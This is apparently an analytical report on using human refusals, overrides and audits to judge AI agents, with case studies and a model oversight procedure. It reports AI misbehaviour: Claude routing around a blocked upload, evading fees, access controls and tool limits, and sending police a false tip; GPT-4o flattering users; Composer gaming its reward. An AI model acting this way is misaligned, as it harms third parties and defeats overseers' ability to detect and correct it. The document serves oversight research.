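If the employer has been enforcing use of the system, it can stop doing so at a few randomly chosen sites. If overrides return to their old level, enforcement had only suppressed them. If they stay low, operators may have learned that the system is good, as Cao and colleagues' sales workers seem to have done, or they may have stopped checking it. A training exercise with some deliberately faulty recommendations can show which explanation is right, because operators who still check the system will reject the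 faulty ones and accept the rest.

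## What refusals and steady use show about AI agents

A user's refusal is harder to interpret when the system is an AI agent, which uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks with limited human direction. A coding agent may read a program, plan a change, edit several files, run tests and submit the result. The user can object at any of these points, and the objection may be to one command, the whole approach or the finished work.

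### Six ways to refuse an agent

| Refusal | What it may reveal | Another possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupting the agent | It is going about the task the wrong way | The user has all the help they need |
| Denying permission for an action | The action is dangerous or outside the task | The user does not understand the command |
| Rejecting a plan | The agent misread what the user wanted | The plan helped the user think of something better |
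| Rejecting or rewriting finished work | The work is wrong or does not fit the project | The reviewer has no time, or does not want AI-written work |
| Reversing a change after accepting it | It had a fault that the review missed | The requirements changed |
| Taking the task back | Checking the agent takes longer than doing the work | The user enjoys the task or wants to stay in practice |

An operator who dismisses an alert rejects a single claim. An agent's finished work may depend on hundreds of steps, so rejecting it doesn't show which step went wrong. Users can also correct an agent by typing another instruction, and that correction may look like ordinary conversation in a log.

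Agents also react to being stopped. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case inside the company, which develops Claude. An upload to an internal drive failed, so Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, but an automated check blocked the attempt. In the factories and hospitals described earlier, workers looked for workarounds. An agent can look for them too, so an investigator has to record what the agent tried next as well as what the user refused.

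### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

The most detailed figures on interruptions come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers the company's coding agent, Claude Code, in late 2025 and early 2026. Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default, but users could choose to approve everything automatically. Those with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% among those with 750. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

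Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. If so, experienced users may interrupt more often even though the agent has not got worse, and approve more actions automatically while still paying attention. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical, stressing that experienced users did not intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit the numbers, since the intervention rate nearly doubled but rose by only four percentage points.

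Part of the rise could come from longer turns, since the rate is measured per turn. Suppose new and experienced users both interrupt once in every 20 minutes of the agent's work. If a new user's turns average one minute, the user interrupts 5% of them. If an experienced user's turns average 1.8 minutes because the agent no longer stops for approval, the user interrupts 9% of them. Measuring interruptions per minute of work would show whether experienced users watch more closely.

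The experienced group also leaves out people who gave up on the agent, such as those who quit after 20 sessions. People who reach 750 sessions have presumably found it useful. The reasons others quit might reveal more about the agent's faults than the habits of those who stayed.

Anthropic used Claude to sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32% of them, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, which comes closest to an informed override. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 19%, the user had enough help, wanted to take the next step personally, or had changed the requirements. These are hardly complaints, so a count of interruptions that ignored the reasons would overstate dissatisfaction.

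For privacy reasons, nobody at Anthropic could read the underlying conversations to check the labels. In a separate study of Claude Code sessions, Anthropic compared similar labels with automatic records and found that more than 90% of sessions labelled as creating or modifying code contained code changes. That is reassuring, but identifying why someone pressed stop is harder than identifying whether they edited code.

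An agent that asks questions can also prevent refusals. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35%). A user who picks the second approach has rejected the first, but this isn't counted as a refusal. Two agents with equally poor first ideas could therefore have very different interruption rates if one asks more often.

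Falling refusals do sometimes accompany better work. Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The fall in interventions is meaningful because Anthropic measured success separately. Even these early adopters, who used Claude frequently, delegated cautiously. When Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers that August, most said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work to Claude.

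### Permission prompts that people stop reading

Claude Code users approved 97% of its requests to carry out an action but rejected 39% of the plans it showed them. Users see far fewer plans, can read them in plain language, and often know what they want only once they see a proposal, so the difference doesn't mean that its actions were better than its plans.

To find out how carefully people read permission requests, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

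These figures can be used to estimate roughly how strongly an approval indicates that a command is safe. Most requests are probably harmless, so suppose that people refuse safe commands 3% of the time and dangerous ones 13.6% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a refusal multiplies the odds of danger by about 4.5. An approval multiplies them by 0.864 ÷ 0.97, or 0.89, so it barely lowers them. Late in a session the multiplier for an approval is 0.98, which makes it almost no evidence of safety. The two refusal rates come from different people, and testers working on someone else's code may take less care than owners. But real users would have to refuse dangerous commands several times as often before their approvals were strong evidence of safety.

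Many users had stopped answering permission requests. By June 2026, 49.5% of those who ran Claude Code from the command line had written rules to approve some commands in advance, and nearly all of them had rules broad enough to let almost any command through. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. These users rejected the prompts but kept using the agent, much as the Alaskan pilots inhibited terrain alerts but kept flying the aircraft. Their workarounds are good evidence that the prompts didn't suit the work, but not that the agent was safe.

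Anthropic responded by having an automated check review each action instead, and made this the default in August 2026. Cursor, a rival coding product, has a similar check, which blocks about 4% of the actions that reach it. The agent often finds another way to proceed, so users are interrupted in only about 7% of chats. As such checks spread, they will block many of the actions that people used to refuse. A company that counts only human refusals could then see those refusals fall sharply even if its agents propose the same actions as before.

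### How often maintainers accept agents' code

Open-source projects keep a public record of the work they reject. Anyone can propose a change, called a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 567 pull requests that people had prepared with Claude Code for 157 projects. Maintainers merged 83.8% of them, compared with 91.0% of similar human-written ones. They merged just over half of the accepted agent-assisted requests unchanged, and the rest needed revisions, often to fix bugs, improve documentation or follow the project's standards.

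When maintainers rejected an agent's pull request, it was often because another solution had replaced it or because it was too large to review, not because the code was wrong. The agent is still partly responsible for a request's size if it rewrote more than the task required. But a rejection is not evidence about the agent if another developer had already fixed the bug.

The 83.8% probably overstates how good the agent's first attempts were, because a person judged each request worth submitting and the data exclude attempts that person discarded or rewrote beforehand.

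METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, avoided this filter by giving agents' work directly to maintainers. In a 2026 study, four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches written by agents from 2024 and 2025. They would not have merged roughly half of the patches that had passed the benchmark's automated tests. Some of these broke other code or failed to solve the problem, and others were of poor quality.

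The maintainers also rejected about a third of a set of human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and METR accounted for this in its estimate. Like the air traffic controllers' rejections of their own solutions, these rejections show why rejection rates should be compared with a human baseline.

### FrontierCode 2.0

A benchmark can remove some of the unrelated reasons for rejecting an agent's work, because its designers set the criteria before the agent starts. Lu, Pan and colleagues at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, presented a test of whether a maintainer would merge an agent's code in *Introducing FrontierCode* (2026). According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the agent works alone on a real issue from a project. Graders then use hidden tests and a list of criteria written by maintainers to check whether the change works, breaks anything else, is clean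 and follows the project's conventions.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version in October. More than 20 open-source developers built the tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each. A solution scores zero if it fails any criterion designated a blocker. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total of the criteria it meets.

| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Drop in percentage points |
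|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for its newer Claude Fable 5.2.

These scores are not acceptance rates. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, passes every blocker on 60 and earns an average of 82% on those 60. Its score is about 49%, although maintainers might merge all 60. Since no solution can earn more than 100%, a score of 49.1% means the agent passed every blocker on at least about 49% of tasks, and possibly many more.

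The new version puts more weight on thoroughness, meaning whether the agent finds problems it should notice without being told. In one kind of task, the instructions describe a bug in one part of the program, and a similar part nearby has the same bug. An agent that fixes only the first has done what the user asked, and a user who tests only the reported bug will probably accept the work. FrontierCode can therefore detect a fault that would produce no refusal. But it can't replace a record of real refusals, because its criteria cover only what the maintainers thought of when they wrote them.

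### Use that managers require or workers fake

Steady use is better evidence that an agent helps when people are free to stop using it. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, told staff that using AI was now a basic expectation and that performance reviews would include questions about it. An employee under such a rule has a reason to use an agent whether or not it helps.

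In a 2025 survey of about 1,000 American professionals by Howdy.com, a staffing company, 16% said they sometimes pretended to use AI at work, and 22% had felt pressure to use it where they were unsure about it. In a survey published the same year by Writer, a company that sells AI software to businesses, 31% of the 800 employees surveyed admitted to undermining their company's AI strategy, for instance by refusing to use its tools. Both companies had a commercial interest in the subject, and both surveys asked about AI in general rather than agents. The surveys are reasonable evidence that some workers fake AI use or quietly refuse it, but not of how common either behavior is.

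Suppose 100 people must use an agent every week, and 60 of them find it useful. If 30 of the other 40 give it a token task to satisfy their manager, logged adoption is 90%. It would also be 90% if only 20 people found the agent useful and 70 of the rest gave it token tasks. The manager would learn more from what happens to the output and when people use the agent. Reports that nobody opens, code that nobody merges and a burst of short sessions just before the monthly usage figures are due would all suggest that people are using the agent for show.

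Defaults can have a similar effect without any pressure. According to Anthropic, the health company Garner Health made the automated check the default for all 550 employees. They may keep using it because they are satisfied with it, or only because few people change their settings. Groups that chose the check are not a fair test either. Anthropic reports that adopters produced about 25% more pull requests, but teams already using agents heavily may have been the most likely to adopt it.

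### The flattering version of GPT-4o

Users can also approve of a system because of its fault. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer a more agreeable answer, and OpenAI believed the new signal had weakened the main one, which had been keeping flattery in check. The update included several other changes, so the ratings were probably only part of the cause.

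The approval continued after training, when a small number of users in a pre-release trial seemed to like the new version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the model because the other results were good. It later called this the wrong decision. The testers had compared many versions of the model, and their unease, a refusal of sorts, turned out to be better evidence than the ratings of a much larger group.

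If people give a thumbs-up more often to flattering answers than to sound ones, collecting more ratings will only make the developer more confident in the wrong conclusion. GPT-4o was working as a chatbot, but an agent trained on its users' approval could learn in the same way to write reassuring reports of its work, and users who rely on those reports would have little reason to object.

### Faults that no user saw

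Other faults produce no refusal because nobody is in a position to notice them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases where Claude exploited software flaws to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and used link shorteners to evade limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact of these cases to be minimal.

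In one automated test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July 2026 it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the tip form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message, in which the model claimed to recall someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. Anthropic's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms.

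Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, ten weeks after the model sent it, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October. They then found it in their records, marked as spam. So the tip had been rejected, but where neither Anthropic nor the detectives would see the rejection. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

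Searching the logs can also miss incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four serious cases in which models broke into real outside systems during security tests. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of them. Anthropic found the fourth, from January, only after discovering in August that the search had missed a set of transcripts. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case as serious.

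All of these incidents occurred in tests or inside Anthropic, so they don't show how often agents misbehave for ordinary users. They show how long a fault can last when it affects someone other than the user. A user who asks an agent for data and gets it has no reason to complain that the agent evaded a fee. The website's owner might complain, but may not know an agent was involved.

Some mistakes can't be reversed either. In the autonomy study, Anthropic classed only 0.8% of agents' actions as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But that is about 8,000 actions in a sample of almost a million.

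### When the agent is right and the expert is wrong

As argued above, a lack of refusals proves little. Refusals may also prove little as agents improve, because even a skilled worker's overrides of a very reliable system are mostly wrong. If only one output in 1,000 were faulty, 1.4% of the overrides by the skilled worker in the earlier example would be right.

Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands suggests that automation has already overtaken people at one narrow task. The automated check reviewed the same 1,053 commands as the testers:

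| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers and the check disagreed 806 times, and the check was right in 800 of those cases. Adding the testers' refusals to the check's would have raised the number of commands caught only from 937 to 943.

However, every command in the table was dangerous, so a check that blocked everything would have been right in all 910 disagreements despite being useless. The actual check doesn't block everything, since only about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, included a block. But a fair comparison would also need safe commands, to show how often people and the check each refuse without good reason. The testers were also tired and working on unfamiliar projects, so the result is weak evidence about an engineer who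 objects to a command on a system she built. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Expert judgement is an imperfect standard, even in projects the experts know well. In 80% of FrontierCode 2.0 tasks, the reference solution differs from the code the project merged, partly because Cognition's audits kept finding subtle problems in the merged code. An AI agent used in those audits found a security flaw, which people confirmed and reported to the maintainers. A maintainer who had rejected an agent's patch because it differed from that code would have been wrong.

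Even a very capable agent won't be right in every kind of disagreement, though. If a user interrupts because she has changed the requirements, she is right about what she wants. An agent that finds a clever way into a website still shouldn't enter without the owner's permission. And an expert may know something the agent was never told, such as what a customer said on the phone, in which case greater capability helps only if it leads the agent to ask.

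Overrides can also lose their value because the work has become too hard to check. If an expert can no longer tell a sound 5,000-line change from a faulty one, she will reject both at about the same rate, and her refusals will carry no information. From the outside, this looks much like the case where the agent is nearly always right, since most of her objections fail in both, but here the agent's work may be unsound.

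### Evidence that an agent should be trusted over the expert

To show that an agent has reached this point on a task, an employer would need to collect disagreements between the agent and experts and settle them by a standard that depends on neither side. Some tasks provide one, such as a computer-checked proof, a laboratory measurement or a test of whether a part fits. For other tasks, other experts can review both answers without knowing which is the agent's, as long as they also see whatever the objecting expert knew.

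The number of disputed cases an employer needs to check before it stops heeding every objection depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose that ignoring a correct objection does 50 times as much harm as heeding a mistaken one. By the break-even rule for overrides, objections are worth heeding as long as more than 1 in 51 of them, or about 2%, are right. If experts are right in none of 100 disputed cases, the true share could still plausibly be as high as 3%, so the employer should keep listening. If they are right in none of 300, the true share is probably below 1%, so heeding every objection probably does more harm than it prevents.

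The employer should also compare objections by type of task and by stated reason, in case the experts are usually right about one group. It should also check a random sample of the work that experts accepted. If that sample contains many faults, the experts can no longer judge the work, and their failed objections do not prove that the agent is sound.

To have a fair chance of being right, the experts also need enough time, access to the agent's steps and few enough cases to stay alert. The same testers refused 17% of dangerous commands early on but only 5% later, a drop too fast to reflect a loss of skill. The result would apply only to the version of the agent and the kind of work tested. OpenAI's update made GPT-4o noticeably worse overnight, so an employer would have to repeat at least part of the comparison whenever the developer changes the model.

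## Deploying AI agents so that refusals can be seen and used

If an organisation waits until people object to an AI agent before deciding how to handle objections, it will have little to compare them with. It may not know how often people refused the previous version, or whether its reviewers can still do the work themselves. No one seems to have tested a complete procedure for avoiding this problem with agents, but the experience of hospitals, factories and airlines suggests most of the steps.

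### Before launch

Suppose a mail-order company wants an agent to settle refund requests, with staff reviewing each decision before any money is paid. Managers might define the goal as closing requests quickly. The staff who handle refunds now would probably add that customers should get what the company owes them and that fraudulent claims should be denied. An agent built only for the managers' goal could meet it by rejecting every complicated claim. So the company should work with those staff to write down the goal and how it will measure success. If reviewers later refuse the agent's decisions, an investigator can then judge both the decisions and the refusals against that written standard rather than against whatever the agent optimises.

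The staff should next go through the cases they handle in a year, including rare ones, and check whether they could get the right result through the agent's normal controls. For example, a customer may have given a crucial detail by phone, where the agent can't access it, or an order may have arrived in two parcels when the form accepts only one. If staff could pay such a customer only by entering a false reason code, the company has found a case that the controls don't fit before launch, much as the guard assessment finds tasks that people can't do with a guard in place. The company can then change the form or keep such cases away from the agent.

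Staff also need a practical way to work without the agent, including access to the payment system, authority to use it, and enough people to cope for a few days. Otherwise they may accept doubtful decisions because refusing them would leave customers waiting for weeks, and a low refusal rate would then be poor evidence that the agent's decisions are sound. Switching the agent off for one afternoon a month would test whether the fallback works.

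### Recording a refusal in seconds

People who have to explain every refusal may enter anything that dismisses the form. At the two Saudi hospitals mentioned earlier, the menu for overriding a medication alert offered eleven reasons. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* found that staff chose "physician approved override" for 43.3% of overrides, which reveals almost nothing about why they overrode the alert. Of the few reasons staff typed themselves, 68% were meaningless strings such as "CCCC".

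The blood pressure alert described earlier had a shorter list and room for comments. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* reports that users left 98 comments, some explaining that the patient could not tolerate the recommended drug or that the alert disrupted the visit. A good form probably has an optional comment field and about five options, each of which would lead someone to check something different.

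| Reason for refusing | What the company would check |
|---|---|
| The decision is wrong | How the agent handles similar requests |
| It lacks a fact | Whether the agent can get that information |
| It breaks a rule | The agent's instructions, and whether the rule still makes sense |
| It is right, but I can't use it | The form, the timing and the workload |
| The request has changed | Nothing, unless this happens often |

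The software can record the rest automatically, including the agent's version, the type of request, the proposed decision and what the agent did after the refusal.

The company should also promise not to use these records in appraisals or layoff decisions, except in cases of deliberate fraud. Someone outside the reviewers' chain of management could hold the names. Deleting them would make it impossible to tell whether all the reviewers had started refusing more often or only one. People are more likely to keep giving reasons if they hear what the company changed as a result.

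### Auditing accepted work as well

Suppose the agent decides 10,000 requests a month and reviewers refuse 600 of its decisions. The company picks 100 refused and 300 accepted decisions at random, and gives them to auditors who don't know which are which but can see everything the reviewers knew. If the auditors find faults in 70 of the refused decisions and 6 of the accepted ones, the company can estimate the whole month:

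| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 420 | 180 | 600 |
| Accepted | 188 | 9,212 | 9,400 |
| Total | 608 | 9,392 | 10,000 |

The reviewers caught about 69% of the faults and refused about 2% of the sound decisions. An audit of refusals alone would have shown that most refusals were right, but not that almost a third of the faults got through. The 69% figure is a rough estimate, because finding 6 faults in a sample of 300 accepted decisions is consistent with anywhere from about 70 to 400 faults among all the accepted decisions. Several months of audits would narrow that range.

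### Why reviewers have to keep their skill

Refusals are informative only while reviewers can tell faulty outputs from sound ones. If years of reviewing reduced the skilled worker in the earlier example to the novice's level, each override would be much weaker evidence of a fault. The override rate would also nearly double, so a manager could easily mistake the reviewer's loss of skill for a decline in the agent's performance.

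*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, describes how this loss can build up even when each act of delegation is reasonable. The evidence that it happens to experts is still thin, and much of it comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence in only one study, in which Budzyń and colleagues followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres before and after the centres began routinely using AI that marks suspicious growths. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found a precancerous growth 28.4% of the time in the three months before the change and 22.4% of the time in the three months after.

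*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists several objections. The patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection, and the study did not report how long doctors spent looking. Neither the number of growths found per examination nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, which would be odd if the doctors had lost skill.

A newer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss. It followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. Among the six experienced doctors, the share of examinations that found a growth of at least 5 mm was 28.3% before AI and 27.2% after. Three of the six got worse and three got better. The results are also consistent with a fall to about 23%, so the study doesn't rule out a loss almost as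 large as the Polish one.

Pedersen and colleagues also point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any loss may therefore fade once people stop using the AI. People who review an agent's work every day are closer to the Polish doctors' situation, so the loss may not fade for them.

Experiments on learning give a clearer idea of what to do about it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports trials with 1,222 people in which AI help improved immediate results, but people then did worse without it and gave up more readily. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that the harm in those trials was concentrated among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. It also describes an experiment in which software engineers who learned a new programming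 library with AI scored 17% lower on a later quiz, and another in which students who had used an assistant scored higher on a later unaided test. In both, people who used the AI to understand the material did better than those who let it do the work, though they had chosen how to use it.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a logic-puzzle experiment, also found that later skill depended more on how much people kept reasoning independently than on how often they asked for help. These experiments mostly involved people learning a skill over a short period, so they are only indirect evidence about experts losing one.

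Still, the refund company could reasonably have reviewers settle some requests entirely without the agent and, on others, write down their own decision before seeing the agent's. No study here establishes how much of this is enough, so the company would have to measure it, perhaps by giving reviewers a training exercise twice a year with known faults mixed in. If reviewers start to miss more faults, the company could increase the unaided work.

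### When the override rate rises after an update

Suppose the company updates its agent. Before the update, expert reviewers overrode 48 of 800 sampled decisions, or 6%. Afterwards they override 88 of 800, or 11%. A standard test compares the difference with what chance would produce:

z = (new rate − old rate) ÷ √[p × (1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sample sizes, and p is the override rate in both samples combined, which is 136 ÷ 1,600, or 8.5%. The denominator is about 1.4 percentage points and the difference is 5 points, so z is about 3.6. If the true override rate had not changed, a difference this large in either direction would occur about once in 3,000 comparisons.

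Something has probably changed, but not necessarily the agent. The formula also treats each decision as independent. Suppose eight reviewers judged 100 decisions each and overrode six each before the update. If seven of them still override six and the eighth now overrides 46, the total is again 88 and z is still 3.6. The first step is therefore to look at each reviewer separately.

The next check is whether the mix of requests has changed. Some requests are routine and others are disputes, which reviewers override more often.

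| | Before the update | After, if only the mix changed | After, if the mix stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine requests | 28 of 700 (4%) | 18 of 450 (4%) | 56 of 700 (8%) |
| Disputes | 20 of 100 (20%) | 70 of 350 (20%) | 32 of 100 (32%) |
| All requests | 48 of 800 (6%) | 88 of 800 (11%) | 88 of 800 (11%) |

In the middle column, the company is simply getting more disputes, perhaps because it is January. In the last column, reviewers override both types more often, so either the agent or the reviewers' standards have changed.

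When reviewers reject more of an agent's decisions after an update, a blind comparison can show whether the agent has changed or the reviewers have become stricter. The company runs both versions of the agent on 800 requests from before the update, and reviewers judge the results without knowing which version produced them. Each request should go to someone who has not handled it before. If reviewers reject 6% of the old version's decisions and 11% of the new version's, the agent has changed. If they reject about 11% of both, the reviewers have become stricter, since they used to reject only 6% of the old version's decisions.

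Even if the agent has changed, it may not be worse. The new version might explain its decisions more clearly, so reviewers notice faults they used to miss. Auditing both versions' decisions would show which makes more mistakes.

*A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) describes a real case of this kind at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. An alert warned staff when a patient was not under the right isolation precautions for an infection. In April 2023, overrides of the alert rose sharply, mostly at one site. Technical staff found no error in the alert's logic and no change to it.

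Interviews turned up several causes, none of them a fault in the software. The hospitals had just stopped requiring masks everywhere, so the rules around the alert had changed. Many of the site's nurses were new, and its patients were more complex than elsewhere. The nurses also thought that checking isolation was the job of the infection control staff, for whom the hospital had originally designed the alert. Al Wahsh and colleagues recommended showing the alert only to those staff.

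The test can also miss a real change. If overrides had risen from 48 to 64, z would be only about 1.6, which could easily be chance, so a company that sees no clear rise can't conclude that the update was harmless. Testing many types of request at once can also produce false alarms. With 40 types and the usual threshold of z = 2, about two will seem to have changed even if the update changed nothing, so it makes sense to confirm such results with a new sample before acting on them.

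### Training an agent on refusals

Singh and colleagues' proposal to train medical AI on overrides is still untested, but Cursor already trains its coding agent, Composer, on users' reactions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle that takes about five hours:

1. Users work with the current version of the agent.
2. Cursor converts their reactions into rewards, which are numbers that score the agent's actions.
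3. It adjusts the model so that actions with higher rewards become more likely.
4. It runs the new version through a set of tests, and releases it if the results are good.

In trials against the previous version, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These gains are modest, but Cursor can repeat the cycle several times a day. This kind of training should work best on faults that recur and that users reliably notice, such as ignoring a project's naming rules, but it can't give the refund agent the contents of a phone call.

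Cursor's agent Composer learned to avoid penalties without doing better work. Cursor had been discarding training examples in which the agent made an invalid request to a tool, such as the one for reading files. The agent learned to make invalid requests on purpose when it was likely to fail, because it then received no penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting those requests as failures.

The second trick was harder to spot because it looked like good behaviour. Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since users could not object to code it had not written. Suppose an agent gains 1 point for an edit that the user keeps, loses 3 for one that the user rejects, and gets 0 for asking a question. An edit with a 30% chance of rejection scores 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points on average, so the agent does better by asking a question, however many it has already asked.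 Cursor noticed that Composer was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when real users are the judges, and that each attempt works like a bug report. This is plausible for cheating that users notice. But refusals penalise only the faults that reviewers see, so an agent can reduce refusals by making its faults harder to see as well as by making fewer of them. Suppose an agent makes 100 faulty decisions a month and reviewers catch 70. After training, it makes 60 and reviewers catch 10. Correct refusals fall by 86%, but the faults that get through rise from 30 to 50.

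The audit of accepted work would reveal this, which is a strong reason to keep its results out of the training data. If the developer trained on them, the agent might learn to get past the auditors too. The developer should also track how many tasks the agent finishes and how many questions it asks, and leave out refusals unrelated to the quality of the work.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act will make parts of this procedure compulsory for systems it classes as high-risk. These include some used in education, hiring, credit scoring and medicine, as *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains. An agent that writes ordinary business software would probably fall outside this category. An employer can't remove a system from the category by adding a reviewer, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary of draft European Commission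 guidelines.

The current wording of Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers, the companies that supply high-risk AI systems, to design them so that they "can be effectively overseen by natural persons". The people responsible for oversight must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to decide, "in any particular situation, not to use the high-risk AI system", to "disregard, override or reverse" its output, and to halt it safely with a stop button or something similar. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", and the oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context.

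The power to refuse belongs only to the people whom the deployer, the organisation using the system, assigns to oversight, and not to every worker who has to follow the system's instructions. But enforcing a high-risk system's output with no one able to override it would be hard to reconcile with the article. Oversight also has to address foreseeable misuse. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act defines such misuse to include use outside the intended purpose that results from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour". Some workarounds would fit that description, so a provider has a legal reason to ask operators about them in advance.

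The deployer has its own duties, set out on the European Commission's *Article 26* page. It must:

- give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- monitor the system, and pass relevant information to the provider;
- suspend use, and tell the provider and the authorities, if it has reason to think that normal use presents a serious enough risk;
- keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months;
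- tell affected workers and their representatives before using the system at work.

*Article 72*, on the European Commission's page, requires providers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform in use. Deployers may supply some of this data, so there is a legal route for refusals to reach the people who can fix the system. But none of these articles explicitly requires deployers to record why someone refused an output, or to audit a random sample of accepted outputs. Six months of logs may also be too little to compare an agent with last year's version.

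A staff chart is weak evidence of oversight. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says the evidence should include a named reviewer, that person's authority to decide, what triggers an intervention and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. Results from exercises with known faults would be better still, because they show whether the reviewer can catch faults.

None of the duties in Articles 14 and 26 applies yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. AI in machinery will come under the separate machinery rules, to which the Commission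 must add equivalent requirements by 2 August 2028.

A high-risk system on the market before its compliance date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. Agents tend to change often, so many could lose this exemption quickly.

### What the procedure costs, and when less will do

Suppose a refund takes 15 minutes by hand and 5 minutes with the agent. On 10,000 requests a month, the agent saves about 1,667 hours. Auditing 400 decisions at 15 minutes each takes 100 hours. Settling 5% of requests by hand adds 83 hours, and giving a reason for 600 refusals takes less than two hours. The total is about 185 hours, or 11% of the saving, not counting the preparation and the monthly afternoon without the agent. A blind comparison of 1,600 decisions would add about 133 hours, so it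 is worth doing only when quicker checks haven't explained a rise in overrides.

The procedure has drawbacks that this sum doesn't include. Customers may wait longer when staff settle their requests by hand, and reviewers may feel that they are the ones being audited. The procedure is also a poor defence against rare disasters, since an agent that makes one ruinous payment in 10,000 would probably pass every monthly audit. Limiting the size of the payments the agent can make on its own would be a better defence.

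A lighter version is enough when mistakes do little harm, are easy to reverse and are obvious to the person who asked for the work. For an agent that drafts summaries of internal meetings, a button for giving a reason, a named person who reads the reasons, and a monthly check of ten accepted summaries would probably be enough. If the company later lets the agent send its summaries to customers, it should adopt the full version, because a mistake can then harm someone who never sees the agent's work being checked.
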